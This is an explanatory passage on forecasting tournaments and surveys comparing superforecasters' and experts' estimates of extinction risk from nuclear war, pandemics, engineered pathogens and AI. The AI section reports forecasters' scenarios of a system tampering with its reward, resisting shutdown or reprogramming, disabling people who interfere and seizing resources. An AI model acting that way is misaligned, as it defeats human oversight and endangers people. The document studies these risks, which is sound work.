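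Newer modelling has added to the list of harms without settling the dispute. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) uses climate simulations to estimate skin cancer deaths from extra ultraviolet light in the United States, China and Russia. It covers a regional war that produces 5 million tonnes of soot and a global war that produces 150 million. A war between India and Pakistan would cause thousands of these deaths, far short of extinction, and the health effects would last for a century. But the simulations begin with the soot already in the atmosphere, so they can't resolve doubts about whether burning cities would put that much there.

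The death toll from a severe nuclear winter would depend on food. Existential Crunch's *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* stresses that the longer-term effects would depend heavily on whether farmers and governments could adapt, for example by using other foods to make up for failed harvests. A forecaster could therefore accept climate models that predict a severe winter and still think extinction very unlikely.

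Some people think even the superforecasters' figure is much too high. *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the risk of nuclear extinction at about six in a trillion a year. The superforecasters' forecast for 2050 works out at about 3.6 in a million a year, some 600,000 times higher. The post assumes that a severe food shortage would give humanity a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, because a typical mammal species lasts a million years. As one commenter objected, that is the lifespan of species in general, not of species short of food.

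Another commenter made the more general point that even a small chance of a much higher risk can greatly raise the average. Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that the yearly risk is practically zero but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is one in 100,000. The average is still one in a million, far above six in a trillion. This is a good reason to distrust extremely low estimates, and it helps explain how someone who finds extinction almost unimaginable could still give a figure like the superforecasters'.

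A third commenter agreed that people overrate nuclear war as a direct cause of extinction but thought the author had neglected its indirect effects. A war might lead a state to release its biological weapons, for instance, or leave a dictatorship in control of the world.

### A larger survey of nuclear experts

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports a later survey by the institute and Open Nuclear Network, which works on nuclear risk. Its respondents included 41 superforecasters and 110 nuclear experts, compared with 13 nuclear experts in the tournament. Respondents estimated how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. The median was 5% among experts (middle half 1% to 18.5%), 1% among superforecasters (middle half 0.15% to 2.3%) and 10% among members of the public.

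These results, from a much larger sample of experts than the tournament's, weaken the case that nuclear winter was the main source of disagreement. A war could kill 10 million people without affecting the climate, yet the experts' estimate of the chance of that many deaths was five times the superforecasters'. In the tournament, the experts' estimate was only twice as high, for a death toll 80 times as large. The groups were therefore quite far apart on the chance of a major nuclear war itself.

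The superforecasters' 1% from 2024 is also hard to reconcile with the tournament. In 2022, superforecasters gave a 1.83% chance that nuclear weapons would kill a tenth of humanity by 2050. Any war that did so would also pass the 2024 threshold of 10 million deaths, so the 2024 figure should be higher. The extra five years in the 2022 forecast don't explain the difference, because the yearly risk is still higher for the larger catastrophe (about 0.07%) than for the smaller one (about 0.05%). The 2024 group was smaller and may have been less worried about Ukraine than forecasters were in the first year of the full-scale invasion. Even so, the difference makes the superforecasters' 2022 figures for nuclear catastrophe look less reliable.

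The survey also asked about events that might happen before 2030 and how much each would change a participant's estimate of the risk of nuclear catastrophe.

| Event before 2030 | Chance: experts | Chance: superforecasters | Effect on risk: experts | Effect on risk: superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate nuclear attack | 1% | 0.5% | 4 times | 6.7 times |
| Launch by a state that wrongly believes it is under attack | 1.3% | 0.1% | 3 times | 3 times |
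| Accidental explosion without leaders' orders | 1% | 0.05% | No change | No change |
| Fighting between Russia and the US, with 500 deaths | 5% | 1.8% | 3.1 times | 2.8 times |
| Chinese invasion of Taiwan | 25% | 19% | 2.3 times | 1.9 times |

The groups mostly agreed about how much each event would matter. They disagreed most about mistakes, with the experts giving a launch in response to a false alarm 13 times the probability that the superforecasters did. This resembles the tournament's argument over near misses. General views on deterrence don't seem to explain the gap, because Williams and colleagues found no significant difference in how many people in each group considered deterrence fragile or robust.

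Experts' forecasts also varied a great deal. The third who were worst at predicting the median expert's forecast gave a median forecast of 25%, compared with 2% for the best third. The most alarmed experts may have been out of touch with their field, but the pattern could also arise because people often assume that others share their views. And the experts who best predicted their colleagues' forecasts for events before 2030 tended to give higher estimates of catastrophe.

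### Natural pandemics

The teams' written arguments about disease, which Williams summarised, address whether a pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within five years, a less severe outcome than extinction.

For natural pathogens, forecasters could draw on centuries of epidemics, though they disagreed about which period to use and how far to trust old death tolls. They most often put the base rate at 0.3% to 0.35% a year, which implies a chance of about 20–24% by 2100. The final medians were much lower, at 3.63% for superforecasters and 8.14% for biorisk experts.

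Forecasters' reasons for the cut were mostly medical, including vaccines, antibiotics, better surveillance of outbreaks and better general health. One team added that many of the worst epidemics struck people with no immunity to a disease that already existed elsewhere, as smallpox did in the Americas. In a connected world, an epidemic on that scale would need a pathogen new to everyone. Forecasters also noted factors that increase the risk, including that travel spreads disease faster, changes in climate and land use may expose people to new pathogens, and ageing populations are more vulnerable.

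The argument about survivors applies to disease too. A single infected visitor could bring a disease to an island that no country would bother to bomb, but the island could refuse visitors, while it would have no way to keep out a nuclear winter. The superforecasters' private answers fit this reasoning, since they thought a natural pathogen was more than 500 times as likely to kill a tenth of humanity as to cause extinction.

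### Engineered pathogens and biological weapons

For deliberate attacks, the base rate was again mostly zero. Most forecasters counted only attacks that had caused the number of deaths in the question, and left out failed or suspected ones. The exception was the question about state attacks that killed at least 1,000 people, for which they usually counted Japan's use of biological weapons against China in the Second World War.

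Many forecasters doubted that states or terrorists would have much use for biological weapons. These weapons are hard to aim, costly to develop and have no record of success, and anyone who wants to kill people has easier methods. Others replied that a state without nuclear weapons might want biological ones as a deterrent, and that a group trying to kill everyone wouldn't care about aim. The second reply matters more for extinction, because the argument that these weapons have little strategic value applies only to attackers who want to win something and survive.

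Most teams expected technology to make pathogens easier to engineer, so that more people could create a dangerous one. Several forecasters thought defence would be harder than attack. Forecasters disagreed about how difficult it would be to make a pathogen deadly and contagious enough to kill everyone, and about whether anyone who had one would manage to use it.

Superforecasters and biorisk experts gave fairly similar answers to the tournament's questions about specific dangers. The table shows the number of events each group expected by 2050, except in the last row.

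| Forecast for 2050 | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory escapes that kill more than 1,000 people | 0.68 | 0.5 |
| Biological attacks that kill more than 1,000 people | 2 | 3.4 |
| Attacks by states that kill more than 100,000 people | 0.15 | 0 |
| Attacks by non-state groups that kill more than 100,000 people | 0.038 | 0 |
| Countries thought to have biological weapons programmes | 7 | 10.5 |

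The experts expected fewer very deadly attacks than the superforecasters did, yet they thought extinction from an engineered pathogen was a hundred times as likely. The institute suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their estimates of total risk with their estimates of particular dangers. Alternatively, the experts may have been considering a danger the questions didn't cover, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen on purpose.

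The form of the questions may also have contributed. Someone who sees a 1% chance of one huge attack should expect 0.01 attacks, but when asked for a number of attacks, many people would simply write zero. The questions about attacks also stopped at 2050, whereas the extinction question ran to 2100. Neither point explains why the superforecasters' extinction figure was so much lower, so the institute's first explanation still seems plausible.​

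### AI and biological risk since the tournament

The institute later studied whether large language models, the technology behind AI chatbots, could help people cause an epidemic. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top forecasters. They asked participants to estimate the risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%. The top forecasters' results were similar, according to the institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

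As in the tournament, the groups gave similar forecasts for a specific and comparatively limited disaster. A death toll of 100,000 is 8,000 times smaller than a tenth of humanity, so the survey can't show which group was right about extinction. It does suggest that the tournament's experts saw some risk of attacks of this size by 2050, even though they forecast none. A steady risk of 0.3% a year would add up to about 8% over 28 years, though the later question covered any human-caused epidemic and different people answered it.

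The experts' median forecast rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants didn't expect this until after 2030, but the researchers found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025. The median rose to 1.25% if AI gave half of non-experts the skills to make a virus. It fell back to 0.4% if AI companies also made their safeguards harder to evade and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders.

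A later trial tested how much AI helped novices with laboratory work. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt a set of tasks. Some novices could use AI models and the internet, and the others could use only the internet. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict how many novices would complete the three main tasks. The median prediction was 27% with AI and 12% without. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Superforecasters came closest and virologists were furthest off, but the groups were too small for firm conclusions.

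Parry and colleagues also asked about the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, this time counting any outbreak, accidental or deliberate, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Among the 65 people who answered both before and after learning the trial's results, the median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The trial used models from summer 2025, and respondents expected later ones to help more. Their median forecast would be 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it.

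## Why AI came first, and why the groups disagreed about its danger

Many forecasters expected some people to survive even the worst nuclear war or epidemic, mostly in remote places. Some said the same about AI. Others replied that an AI system might set out to remove every threat to itself, or change the planet so much that nobody could live on it. This difference between AI and the other risks probably explains why the superforecasters ranked AI first for extinction but not for catastrophe.

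Hadshar sorted the arguments about AI in the teams' rationales. Most concern whether very capable AI will arrive by 2100, whether it could kill nearly everyone, whether it would have any reason to, and whether people would give it enough control.

### Would AI be capable enough in time?

Some forecasters who gave low estimates argued that a catastrophe would require artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost any intellectual work people can. They thought the method behind recent progress, training larger neural networks on more data, might stall before reaching AGI. AGI would then require breakthroughs that nobody can date, and earlier predictions of AGI had failed. One team also expected criminals, protesters and hostile governments to slow progress by attacking AI systems, for example by tampering with their training data.

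Forecasters with higher estimates replied that AI had recently improved faster than many experts had predicted. They pointed to abilities nobody had programmed, such as simple arithmetic in GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020. Some also thought progress could suddenly speed up once AI could do AI research, because each improved system would help build the next.

Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, found it hard to change sceptics' minds on this. In an account quoted in a comment on Hadshar's post, McCluskey says many superforecasters took recent progress for the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. McCluskey had the most success with someone who couldn't see how AI could understand cause and effect. McCluskey pointed that person to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who studies causation, which persuaded them that the problem might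 be solvable.

### Could it kill nearly everyone?

One team thought that perhaps the most common argument against extinction was how hard it would be to kill all but 5,000 people. Another noted that about two million people live in the Sahara, and that about 10,000 people belong to uncontacted tribes that need nothing from the rest of the world. A third compared such people to raccoons, which humans have no reason to exterminate because they pose so little threat.

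Sceptics also argued that an AI system would need time to take over chip factories, mines and robots, and that several of the world's most powerful armed forces would probably try to stop it. One team added that AI able to help design a biological weapon might also help design a vaccine.

Worried forecasters listed many ways AI could cause extinction, including engineered pathogens, nuclear war, tiny self-replicating machines, control of supply chains, and technology that nobody has thought of yet. One team doubted several of these, pointing out, for instance, that creating a new pathogen takes a lot of laboratory work as well as intelligence. The worried side answered that a dangerous system might need to succeed only once.

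The argument about remote people also assumes that an AI system would have to track them down. Some forecasters imagined it killing them as a side effect of removing oxygen from the air to stop metal corroding, or of cooling the planet to suit its computers. These examples are far-fetched and would require enormous industrial capacity, but if anything like them happened, living on a Pacific island would not protect people.

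### Would it have a reason to?

Sceptics saw no reason to expect AI to intend harm. They argued that a vastly superior AI might take as little notice of people as people take of ants, and that if it did interfere, it might prefer to control them because they could be useful. It could also find far more resources in space than on Earth.

The main reply was that an AI system could be dangerous without malice. Developers often train AI by giving it a numerical reward for doing what they want. One team's AI expert argued that a capable system might find it easier to tamper with the reward than to earn it. People who noticed would want to reprogram the system or shut it down. The system could protect its reward only by preventing them, which might mean disabling anyone able to interfere. It might also take over resources that people need to survive, to gain ever more computing power. Another team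 worried that rival AI systems might fight each other and wipe out humanity as a by-product.

Instrumental convergence is the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to develop the same subgoals, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. If this is right, most of the goals an advanced AI might have could be dangerous, but if it is wrong, perhaps only a small fraction would be. The tournament's participants had little direct evidence either way, so their forecasts depended in large part on how far they trusted a theoretical argument.

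### Would people give it control?

Several forecasters couldn't imagine anyone letting AI control nuclear weapons. One argued that nuclear warfare involves unavoidable delays, so faster decisions would bring no benefit, and a system that misread its sensors could start a war. Others expected governments to regulate AI once it became dangerous and safety research to keep growing. They also thought some AI systems could restrain others.

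Those who disagreed thought people would gradually hand over control to AI because it would be efficient and convenient. Armed forces already want to respond faster to a suspected attack, and companies have strong reasons to put profit before caution. Some forecasters thought that safety research was falling behind and that the threat sounded too strange for people to take seriously. If AGI arrived suddenly, developers might have few chances to correct mistakes.

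### Why AI ranked first even among sceptics

Most of the sceptics' arguments are reasons to think an AI catastrophe won't begin: AI may arrive too late, have no motive or never gain enough control. These arguments mostly no longer apply once AI has killed a tenth of humanity, because by then it has evidently become powerful enough and escaped control. Humanity might still survive because people may fight back, or because some may be too remote to be worth pursuing.

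Nuclear weapons, by contrast, already exist, and many forecasters took the chance of a huge war seriously. Their strongest arguments against extinction concerned what would happen after such a war began. A war ends when the combatants stop or run out of missiles, and an epidemic slows when people isolate themselves or become immune. But an AI system trying to eliminate humanity could keep changing its methods, and could use both war and disease.

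The superforecasters' medians fit this explanation. They imply an 18% chance that an AI catastrophe would end in extinction, compared with about 2% for a nuclear catastrophe. If the AI figure had also been 2%, their forecast for AI extinction by 2100 would have been about 0.04%, and AI would have ranked below nuclear weapons.

### Separating timing from danger

The experts may have forecast a higher risk from AI because they expected AGI sooner or because they thought it more dangerous. A survey after the tournament helps to roughly separate these explanations. Participants estimated how likely extinction would be if AGI had arrived by 2070, then answered the same question for "transformative AI".

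The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or that changes the world as profoundly as such AI would. It counted AI as transformative if, in at least one year, the world economy was more than 15% larger than in any earlier year. The table gives the medians Hadshar reports for the people who answered.

| Extinction forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' figure as a multiple |
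|---|---|---|---|
| By 2100, with no condition | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| By 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| By 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |
| By 2100, given transformative AI by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3 |
| By 2200, given transformative AI by 2070 | 3% | 5% | 1.7 |

A forecaster's total risk of AI extinction by 2100 has two parts:

*total risk = (chance of AGI by 2070 × risk if it arrives) + (chance of no AGI by 2070 × risk if it doesn't)*

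Suppose the second part is zero, so that AI can cause extinction this century only if AGI arrives by 2070. Dividing the total risk by the risk given AGI then gives the implied chance of AGI by 2070, which is 22.5% for the superforecasters (0.225% divided by 1%) and about 33% for the experts (2% divided by 6%).

On these figures, the experts gave AGI about 1.5 times the superforecasters' probability of arriving by 2070, and six times their probability of causing extinction by 2100 if it did. Multiplying these ratios gives the ninefold gap between the groups' overall forecasts, so most of the disagreement seems to have been about how dangerous AGI would be.

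The result changes with the other definition. Given transformative AI, the experts' estimate of the risk was only three times the superforecasters'. The implied chance of transformative AI by 2070 is still 22.5% for the superforecasters but rises to 67% for the experts. This difference is also threefold, so timing and danger would contribute equally to the gap between the groups' forecasts.

The assumption behind these sums is wrong. In the same survey, the superforecasters directly forecast a median 13% chance of AGI by 2070, well below the implied 22.5%. Multiplying 13% by their 1% risk gives 0.13%, so about two-fifths of their total risk must come from futures without AGI by 2070. For example, AGI might arrive in 2080, or a less capable system might start a nuclear war.

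The mismatch is far worse for transformative AI. The superforecasters gave it only a 3.75% chance by 2070, which accounts for a sixth of their total risk. The even split between timing and danger is therefore not a reliable estimate. The assumption affects only the timing figures, because the sixfold and threefold gaps in danger come directly from the participants' answers.

Caution is also warranted because the calculation divides one group median by another, and combines tournament forecasts with answers to a later survey that didn't define extinction. Only 21 to 23 AI experts answered. A commenter under Hadshar's post also noticed that the superforecasters' 1% looks rounded. If the unrounded median were 0.55%, the experts' figure would be 11 times as high instead of six.

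The disagreement about danger was partly about timing. Assuming AGI by 2070, the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk tripled when the deadline moved from 2100 to 2200, while the experts' estimate rose only from 6% to 7%. This narrowed the gap, leaving the experts' estimate 2.3 times the superforecasters'. The superforecasters apparently thought AGI could exist for decades before causing human extinction.

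### A longer attempt at persuasion

The two groups barely converged in the tournament, and some readers suspected that they hadn't engaged properly with each other's arguments. The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with a smaller study, an adversarial collaboration in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reported the results in 2024.

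The researchers chose 22 people who disagreed strongly. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had all put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament and stood out for careful reasoning. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well, and the organisers expected each of them to give a figure above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, recommended many of them. Because participants were chosen for their disagreement, the size of the gap between the groups can't be used to estimate how much experts in general disagree. The concerned group was also much more worried than the tournament's AI experts.

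Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read background material, argued on a forum and held about 35 moderated one-hour video calls. Most sceptics also attended question-and-answer sessions with AI risk experts. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

The two groups' forecasts still hardly changed. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed the change to growing attention to AI from governments and the public after OpenAI released GPT-4.

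So lack of engagement seems a poor explanation for the disagreement. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris there was no evidence that even 1,000 hours would have produced agreement. However, summarizing an argument doesn't prove deep understanding of it, and a few participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them.

The difficulty of killing the last survivors wasn't the main explanation either. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, which wouldn't require reaching people in the most remote places. The concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%, a smaller gap than for existential catastrophe but still very large.

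### Looking for evidence that would settle it

The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers by 2030 would change their forecasts for 2100. The best question for bringing the sides together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory.

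Even this would do little to bring one pair of participants closer to agreement. The sceptic put the risk of existential catastrophe at 0.2% and the concerned participant put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If METR found these abilities, the concerned participant would rise to 30.5% while the sceptic would barely move, widening the gap to about 30 points. If it didn't, the concerned participant would drop to 19.4%, narrowing the gap to about 19. The researchers combined the pair's forecasts into a 22% chance that METR would find the abilities. The expected gap is therefore a little under 22 points, about one point smaller than the original.

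If METR found these abilities, other sceptics would react more strongly, raising their median risk estimate tenfold, to 1%. But they gave such a finding only a 1% chance, while the concerned group gave it 25%. The sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour before worrying much, and didn't expect to see it by 2030.

Faster American economic growth by 2030 or a law requiring safety tests would not change the median person's forecast on either side, though both were popular topics. Participants disagreed about the effect of much faster growth. Ten of the 22 thought that world growth above 15% in some year before 2070 would mean more danger, eight thought it would mean less, and four saw no effect. Some took such growth as a sign that people had learned to control powerful AI. This may be why the tournament's experts thought transformative AI, which the survey had defined by the same growth threshold,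 was less dangerous than AGI.

The two sides also disagreed about whether such growth would happen. The concerned group's median forecast was 43% and the sceptics' was 2%, and the two groups' individual forecasts did not overlap.

### The deeper disagreements

The two sides' longer-term forecasts were surprisingly close. The sceptics gave a median 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people's mental abilities in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the concerned group gave 88%. They also gave similar chances of a very bad outcome within 1,000 years, such as extinction, the loss of half the world's population, or a severe fall in human well-being.

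| When AI first causes a very bad outcome | Sceptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

The columns don't sum to 100% because each entry is a separate median. The concerned group expected nearly all of the risk to fall in this century, while the sceptics expected most of it to come later. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group gave a median of 2045 and the sceptics 2450. Three sceptics answered "never".

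The sceptics had several reasons for expecting such a long delay after AI became good at most mental work. Some important tasks might still need people, as driving did long after the first self-driving cars. Robots might improve more slowly than software, which would limit AI's power over the physical world. People might also decide not to use powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive. The sceptics gave this last outcome a 20.4% chance by 2100, while the concerned group gave it 4%.

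Timing doesn't explain the whole disagreement. The groups were furthest apart on whether AI would cause extinction without anyone misusing it. The concerned group's median probability that an AI system would deliberately cause extinction by 2100 was 12%, while the sceptics' was 0.02%, a 600-fold difference. For extinction through human misuse of AI, the medians were 0.5% and 0.03%, a 17-fold difference. Much of the argument was therefore about the goals AI systems would develop. The sceptics accepted that dangerous goals were possible but saw no good reason to think them likely.

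Rosenberg and colleagues found that most of the written disagreement fell into four areas: how soon AI would become powerful enough, how common dangerous goals would be, how hard it would still be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The tournament's teams had argued over much the same points in 2022.

The groups' disagreement reflected different starting assumptions. The sceptics noted that the world usually changes slowly, and that humanity would die out only if many things went wrong. The concerned group noted that the arrival of humans had wiped out many less intelligent species, and that people would need many things to go right to survive alongside a superior intelligence.

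The choice of whether to treat extinction or survival as the outcome that requires several steps can easily produce the whole gap. If extinction requires five independent failures, each with a 40% chance, its probability is about 1%. If survival requires five independent successes, each with an 80% chance, the probability of extinction is about 67%. Neither set of numbers looks extreme, though the real steps are unlikely to be independent. In one call, a concerned participant asked why the world's complexity should favour survival, when most unforeseen outcomes might be bad. The sceptic thought that theories usually fail in a complicated world. They ended the call without finding any evidence that would settle the disagreement.

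### Timing since the tournament

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive have changed a good deal since 2022. The most recent large comparison is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports a survey from April and May 2026. The survey is part of the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which puts monthly questions to AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters.

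Respondents forecast whether most of a panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. The question defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional in the top 10% on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as a person. The median forecast was 80% among both experts and superforecasters.

The superforecasters' doubts about AI's progress had been prominent in 2022, but their median date for AGI was now 2047, slightly earlier than the experts' 2050. Both dates assume that AGI arrives by 2100. The superforecasters gave a 20% chance that it wouldn't, so their overall chance of AGI by 2047 was about 40%.

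In the survey after the tournament, the superforecasters gave AGI only a 13% chance of arriving by 2070. The change is large, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the respondents were different and the 2026 definition is easier to meet, since it leaves out physical work. The panel's experts also come from a wider range of fields than the tournament's AI specialists, so the new order doesn't show that the 2022 experts have become more cautious.

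More reliable evidence that views changed comes from people who answered the panel's question about AI's importance twice, nine months apart. The question used a ten-point scale, with credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The average level expected for AI in 2040 rose from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters and from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts. The superforecasters' average rose nearly twice as much, which cut the gap between the groups by about half.

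None of these dates is very stable. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two forecasters known for the scenario *AI 2027*, pushed their AGI dates back during 2025 and then brought them forward again in 2026. Groups with similar medians can also have wide disagreement within them. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the total variation in the panel's forecasts up to 2025 came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

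Even if the groups agreed on when AGI would arrive, they would still disagree about its danger. Suppose both now gave AGI a 60% chance by 2070 but kept the risks they stated after the tournament, 1% for the superforecasters and 6% for the experts. Their estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 from AGI arriving by 2070 would then be 0.6% and 3.6%, still a sixfold gap. The superforecasters' figure might rise further, because an earlier arrival would leave more of the century for something to go wrong. The 2026 update didn't include a question about extinction, so it doesn't show whether the superforecasters' view of the danger has changed too.

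## Whether the participants' backgrounds and outlook explain the gap

Experts and superforecasters disagreed about how dangerous AI would be even when asked to assume that AGI had arrived. The two groups had also joined the tournament by different routes, and they had different jobs, acquaintances and perhaps temperaments. Any of these differences could raise or lower a whole group's risk estimates, regardless of the actual danger.

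### Who signed up

About 42% of the experts (roughly 34 people) and 9% of the superforecasters (roughly eight) had attended an effective altruism meetup, according to a passage of the full report that a reader quotes under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and many of its members think preventing human extinction is one of the best ways to do that. In the previous year, 44% of the experts and 11% of the superforecasters had spent more than 200 hours working directly on existential risk.

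This probably pushed the experts' figures up. People who think extinction is likely have a reason to attend such meetups, and those who attend will hear arguments for that view. They could still be right, since anyone who studies a danger and finds it serious will tend to seek out others working on it. But a group recruited partly through the movement will contain more worried people than a random sample of specialists would.

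The effect could be large. If 42 of 100 experts had been to a meetup, and all 42 gave higher forecasts than the other 58, removing them would lower the median from the middle of the original ranking to about 29th from the bottom. In the institute's 2024 survey of nuclear experts, the forecast a quarter of the way up the ranking was 1%, compared with a median of 5%. If the AI forecasts were similarly spread out, such a perfect split between meetup-goers and the rest could account for much of the eightfold gap on AI extinction. The real split must have been much weaker. The 42% figure also covers experts of every kind, so the share of meetup-goers among the AI specialists may have been different.

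If the movement shaped the experts' views, their ranking should resemble the one its members usually give, such as Ord's in his book. Another commenter under the announcement notes that Ord put the existential risk from nuclear war over a century at 0.1%, a hundredth of his figure for AI and about a thirtieth of his figure for engineered pathogens. In the tournament, the nuclear experts' figure for extinction from nuclear war was almost a fifth of the AI experts' figure for extinction from AI, and the superforecasters' ratio was nearly the same. The experts therefore don't look like followers of Ord on nuclear war, and the commenter was surprised that people so close to the movement had rated the risk so high.

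Ord rated engineered pathogens a third as dangerous as AI, and the biorisk experts' 1% is also a third of the AI experts' 3%. The superforecasters put the risk from pathogens at about one thirty-eighth of the risk from AI. If ties to the movement changed the experts' ranking, they may have done so by raising pathogens above nuclear weapons. But there were only seven biorisk experts, so the match with Ord could easily be a coincidence. AI's first place is harder to explain by ties to the movement, because the superforecasters also ranked AI first and few of them had been to one of its meetups.

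In the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger described two other selection effects, both of which would make the gap look smaller than it is. The most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend 50 hours forecasting them, which would make the experts' figures too low. Three superforecasters told Karger they wouldn't take part because they didn't consider the risks serious and thought the experts were wrong. If others stayed away for the same reason, the superforecasters' figures are too high.

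Neither effect seems large on the available evidence. Adding three very low forecasts to the 88 that superforecasters gave for AI would move the median by only one or two places in the ordered list of forecasts. Karger doubts that many worried experts were missing from the tournament, because the experts' forecasts resemble those from earlier surveys. The resemblance is only weak evidence, since people also chose whether to answer those surveys.

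Nobody knows what population the experts represent. About 500 people applied, and the organisers chose more experts for the subjects with more questions, so AI specialists were the largest group. Karger calls the result a convenience sample and accepts that its members were probably younger than most people's idea of an expert. He would have preferred to invite people at random from a defined list of, say, 2,000, so that readers could tell what group the volunteers resembled.

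### Who dropped out

Dropout rates of 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts would leave about 72 superforecasters and 39 experts at the end. This is consistent with the turnout Williams reports for the last pathogen survey.

The commenter who pointed out these rates thinks they are a clue to the experts' personalities. Superforecasters already see themselves as people who take part in forecasting tournaments. Joining one is a much odder decision for an expert, and half of them seem to have changed their minds. The experts who signed up anyway may therefore have been unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI will cause human extinction. The commenter suggests giving participants a personality test and recruiting a comparison group of academics who work on unrelated subjects.

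Differences in open-mindedness would fit the fact that the groups disagreed more about an AI catastrophe than a nuclear one, since people don't need to be open-minded to imagine nuclear catastrophe. But the arguments about AI itself could produce the same pattern. The experts who dropped out may have done so because they have demanding jobs, and Karger thinks they lacked the time.

The effect of dropout on the results depends on the hazard. The medians for AI and nuclear weapons seem to include the last forecasts of people who left. Karger reports that the AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3% during the tournament. If the experts who left would also have lowered their forecasts, the final figure should be below 3% and the gap smaller.

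Karger expects that the participants who dropped out would have changed their views even less than those who stayed, who mostly changed little. Nobody can check this, and he agrees that the dropout was a big problem for measuring how far people's views moved. The final pathogen figures come only from people who finished, so the loss of half the biorisk experts could have pushed those figures up or down.

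### Pessimism about everything

The institute found that forecasts were highly correlated across hazards, with participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tending to give higher ones for disease and nuclear war. This suggests that part of the disagreement was about how fragile the world is and had little to do with any particular hazard.

Forecasters can differ in general outlook and still rank the hazards in the same order. Suppose one forecaster gives AI a 0.4% chance of causing extinction, nuclear weapons 0.08% and engineered pathogens 0.01%. A more pessimistic forecaster gives estimates ten times as high: 4%, 0.8% and 0.1%. In a group of such people, estimates for the three hazards would be perfectly correlated, and everyone would still put AI first and pathogens last. For outlook to change the order, it would have to raise some estimates by a larger factor than others.

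The participants' outlook seems to have affected some forecasts more than others. Before the tournament, Karger thought the experts might be more worried about everything, perhaps because they were worse at judging small probabilities. The exception was asteroids and other non-anthropogenic risks. Karger gives the experts' median for extinction from these by 2100 as 0.004%, virtually the same as the superforecasters', so the experts didn't inflate every small probability. Geological and astronomical records give forecasters a base rate for such events, which leaves little room for temperament to affect their estimates. AI has no such record, so a person's general sense of how badly things tend to go can make much more difference.

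The tournament's nuclear forecasts allow a rough estimate of how much of the AI gap comes from outlook. Experts from other fields, notably AI, put the chance of nuclear extinction by 2100 at 0.19%, about 2.6 times the superforecasters' 0.074%. They had no special knowledge of nuclear weapons, so this factor may mostly reflect their outlook. On AI extinction, the AI experts' figure was 7.9 times the superforecasters'. Dividing 7.9 by 2.6 leaves a factor of about three that is specific to AI. For catastrophe, the experts' figure was twice the superforecasters' for nuclear weapons and 5.6 times for AI, which leaves a similar factor of 2.8.

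These calculations are rough, because the non-specialist group also includes biologists and climate experts, and outlook may matter more for AI than for nuclear war. Still, they suggest that general pessimism explains a substantial part of the gap on AI and that views about AI itself explain at least as much.

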